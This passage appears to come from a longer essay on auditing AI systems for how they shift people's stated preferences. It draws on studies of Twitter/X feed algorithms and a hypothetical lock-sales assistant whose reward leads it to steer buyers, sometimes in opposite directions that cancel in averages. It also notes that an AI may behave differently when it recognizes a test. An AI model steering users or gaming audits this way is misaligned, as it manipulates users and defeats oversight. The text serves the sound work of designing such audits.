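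In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. They gathered the first ten posts from each person's personalized feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about every post, including whether the person wanted to see posts like it. Participants rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower.

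Twitter's experiments had found that the personalized feed kept people on the site longer. A company that measured what people want by time spent would have concluded that they preferred the algorithm's choices, including its choices of political posts. Users' answers to a fixed question contradict this for political posts, though the question could have been worded differently. The study doesn't show that the algorithm had changed what anyone wanted. Its baseline may also partly reflect the algorithm's earlier influence, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them. Twitter's 1% group was better protected from this influence because its members had never had a personalized feed.

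An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, shows more clearly how much this protection matters. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, and then surveyed them. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among these, switching the algorithm on raised the share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points and lowered the share with a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by 7.4 points. Among people already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on political attitudes.

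The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, and that people keep following those accounts after it is turned off. If so, moving existing users to a neutral questioner doesn't undo the earlier influence, so they make a poor holdout group.

The contrast between switching on and switching off is less certain than it appears from the two separate results. If switching off undid the effect of switching on, the two changes would add up to zero. Their sum is 6.6 points for opinions of Zelensky (95% interval about 0.2 to 13) and 4.5 points for the Trump investigations (about −0.9 to 9.9). People who had chosen the chronological feed may also be easier or harder to influence than those who hadn't. Even so, this experiment comes closest to showing that a deployed system changed people's answers to questions it didn't ask.

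### How long a result lasts

An audit describes the version of the system that was tested. Twitter kept changing its algorithm during the long experiment, and it used differences between the two groups to decide how. By 2020 the personalized feed was therefore partly a product of the experiment that Huszár and colleagues used to evaluate it. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King’s Court*, by Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, used feeds collected after Twitter changed hands and again found that the algorithm gave right-leaning accounts more exposure. The earlier result had held up, but the comparison had to be repeated to establish that.

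An auditor should repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model, its instructions or its reward, or retrains it on a large amount of new data. A change in the market can matter just as much. Installers were busy that week, so the lock assistant's reward favoured questions that steered buyers away from them. If the self-fitting locks sell out instead, the same reward favours questions that steer buyers towards installers, and the assistant may gradually start asking those even though nobody has changed the code. The auditor should also repeat the audit if the developer uses its results to adjust the system, preferably with questions the developer hasn't seen, because the system may have improved only on the questions in the first audit.

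A small permanent control group can show when a full audit is due. If 100,000 buyers a month use the assistant and a random 1% of them get neutral questions, an auditor can reliably detect a gap of about 4.5 percentage points between the two groups' answers each month. A change in that gap from one month to the next must be at least about 6.3 points to be reliably detected, because both months' estimates are uncertain. If the influence grew by one point a month, the auditor would usually miss it until comparing months at least seven apart. Twelve tests a year also produce more false alarms than one, so each needs a stricter significance threshold.

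A frozen copy of each audited version helps the auditor explain a change. The auditor can assign some of this month's buyers to last year's assistant and others to the current one. Both groups are this month's buyers, so any difference between them comes from the assistant. The test conversations should resemble ordinary ones as closely as possible, because an AI system may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

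### When the pushes cancel

A system that knows something about each person can push people in opposite directions. In the earlier example, half of the buyers had tight budgets. When asked the plain question, 60% of them and 30% of the others chose self-fitting, for an average of 45%. Suppose the assistant instead asks budget buyers about saving the fee and everyone else about the safety of a professional job, and the figures become 75% and 15%. The average is still 45%, so the audit finds no difference, although the assistant has moved each group by 15 points. This is a practical example of a process that is unriggable but influenceable.

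Studies of X's feed have found differences between groups that an average would hide. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users about their values and compared the answers with the values expressed in the posts that the algorithm promoted. The average correlation was −0.150, but it was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a second study, the correlations were −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. Neither study had a control group, so these correlations don't show that the feed changed anyone's values. The gap may exist because Democrats more often reply to posts they disagree with, and the algorithm treats a reply as a sign of interest.

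The simplest test for personalized steering is to compare the arms within subgroups. For the lock buyers, about 150 people per arm in each budget group would be enough to detect the 15-point effects reliably. As before, the questioning must not affect who is in each group. If budget buyers are defined as those who mention money to the assistant, a question about fees will add people to that group, and the budget buyers in the two arms will no longer be comparable. The auditor also has to choose the right groups, and a system trained on millions of conversations may respond to traits the auditor didn't think of.

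Comparing whole distributions doesn't require a list of groups. Suppose the assistant records interest in self-fitting on a scale from 1 to 5. With neutral questions, the shares of buyers at scores 1 to 5 are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. If steering pushes some undecided buyers to each end, each score might get 20%. The average is 3 in both cases, but a chi-squared test, which compares the shares at every score, would usually detect the difference with about 90 people per arm. This works only if steering changes the overall shape. When the record is a plain yes or no, the percentage is the whole distribution, so the test can't detect the opposite pushes in the lock example. It also misses steering that moves some people from 1 to 5 and just as many from 5 to 1.

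A more flexible method is to train a classifier to predict which arm each person was in from their record and whatever the auditor knew about them beforehand. The auditor trains it on some of the people and tests it on the rest. If the policies make no difference to the records, its test accuracy can't exceed 50% in the long run.

For the lock buyers, a good classifier would guess "steered" for budget buyers recorded as choosing self-fitting and for other buyers recorded as choosing an installer. It would be right 57.5% of the time, and about 270 test cases would usually be enough to distinguish that from chance. Apart from sampling error, the policy must have changed the records of at least 15% of buyers, which is twice the excess over 50%. The comparison of averages put this minimum at zero.

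Without the buyers' budgets, the classifier would do no better than chance. It shouldn't get the transcripts, because it would then identify each assistant by its wording, which isn't evidence about the answers. Profiles written by two assistants can also differ in style, so the auditor should reduce them to a common set of scores or use people's answers to a later fixed questionnaire instead.

Testing many subgroups also increases the risk of false alarms. The auditor can divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, but with 20 subgroups each test then needs almost twice as many people. The auditor can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are mistaken. Milli and colleagues tested 26 outcomes and report that all their significant results still held with this rate set at 1%.

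Gauthier and colleagues dealt with the problem by combining all their questions about policies and current events into one index, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations when they switched the algorithm on. An index is a good choice if the effects are expected to go in the same direction. With personalized steering, opposite effects can cancel out in an index, as in any average. A classifier is better in that case because it also provides a single test but doesn't require the effects to agree. An auditor can also search freely for affected subgroups in one half of the data, then test only the most promising ones in the other half.

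### What respondents think their answers are for

People may answer differently if they know that an AI system will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Participants responded to 24 proposals for dividing $10. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training.

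People who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than people who didn't, at a cost to themselves. The groups did not differ significantly on offers of $4 or more. In a second experiment, people did the same for an AI that only others would meet, which suggests they weren't just hoping for better offers from it later. The training group also saw a picture of a webcam on every round, so feeling watched could account for part of the effect.

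The change in behavior can persist after people stop training the AI. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), the same researchers invited people back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still behaved as they had while training it. It is also hard to predict in which direction people will change their behavior when they believe they are training an AI. In three further experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), people mostly rejected unfair offers, even though they could have earned more, both immediately and later, by teaching the AI to accept them.

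People in every arm of an audit therefore have to believe the same thing about how their answers will be used. Suppose the lock assistant tells buyers that it learns from their replies, while buyers who get the fixed questionnaire are told only that a research team will read theirs. If the assistant's notice raises the share choosing self-fitting by 6 points, and its questions raise it by another 4, the auditor will wrongly attribute the whole 10-point gap to the questions.

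Giving both groups the assistant's notice would fix the comparison but deceive the reference group, whose answers don't train any learner. A notice that the company may use answers to train or test its AI systems would be true for both groups. The auditor can also randomize the notice within each group to measure how much it affects answers. Another reason to keep existing users out of the reference group is that they have formed habits while teaching an assistant.
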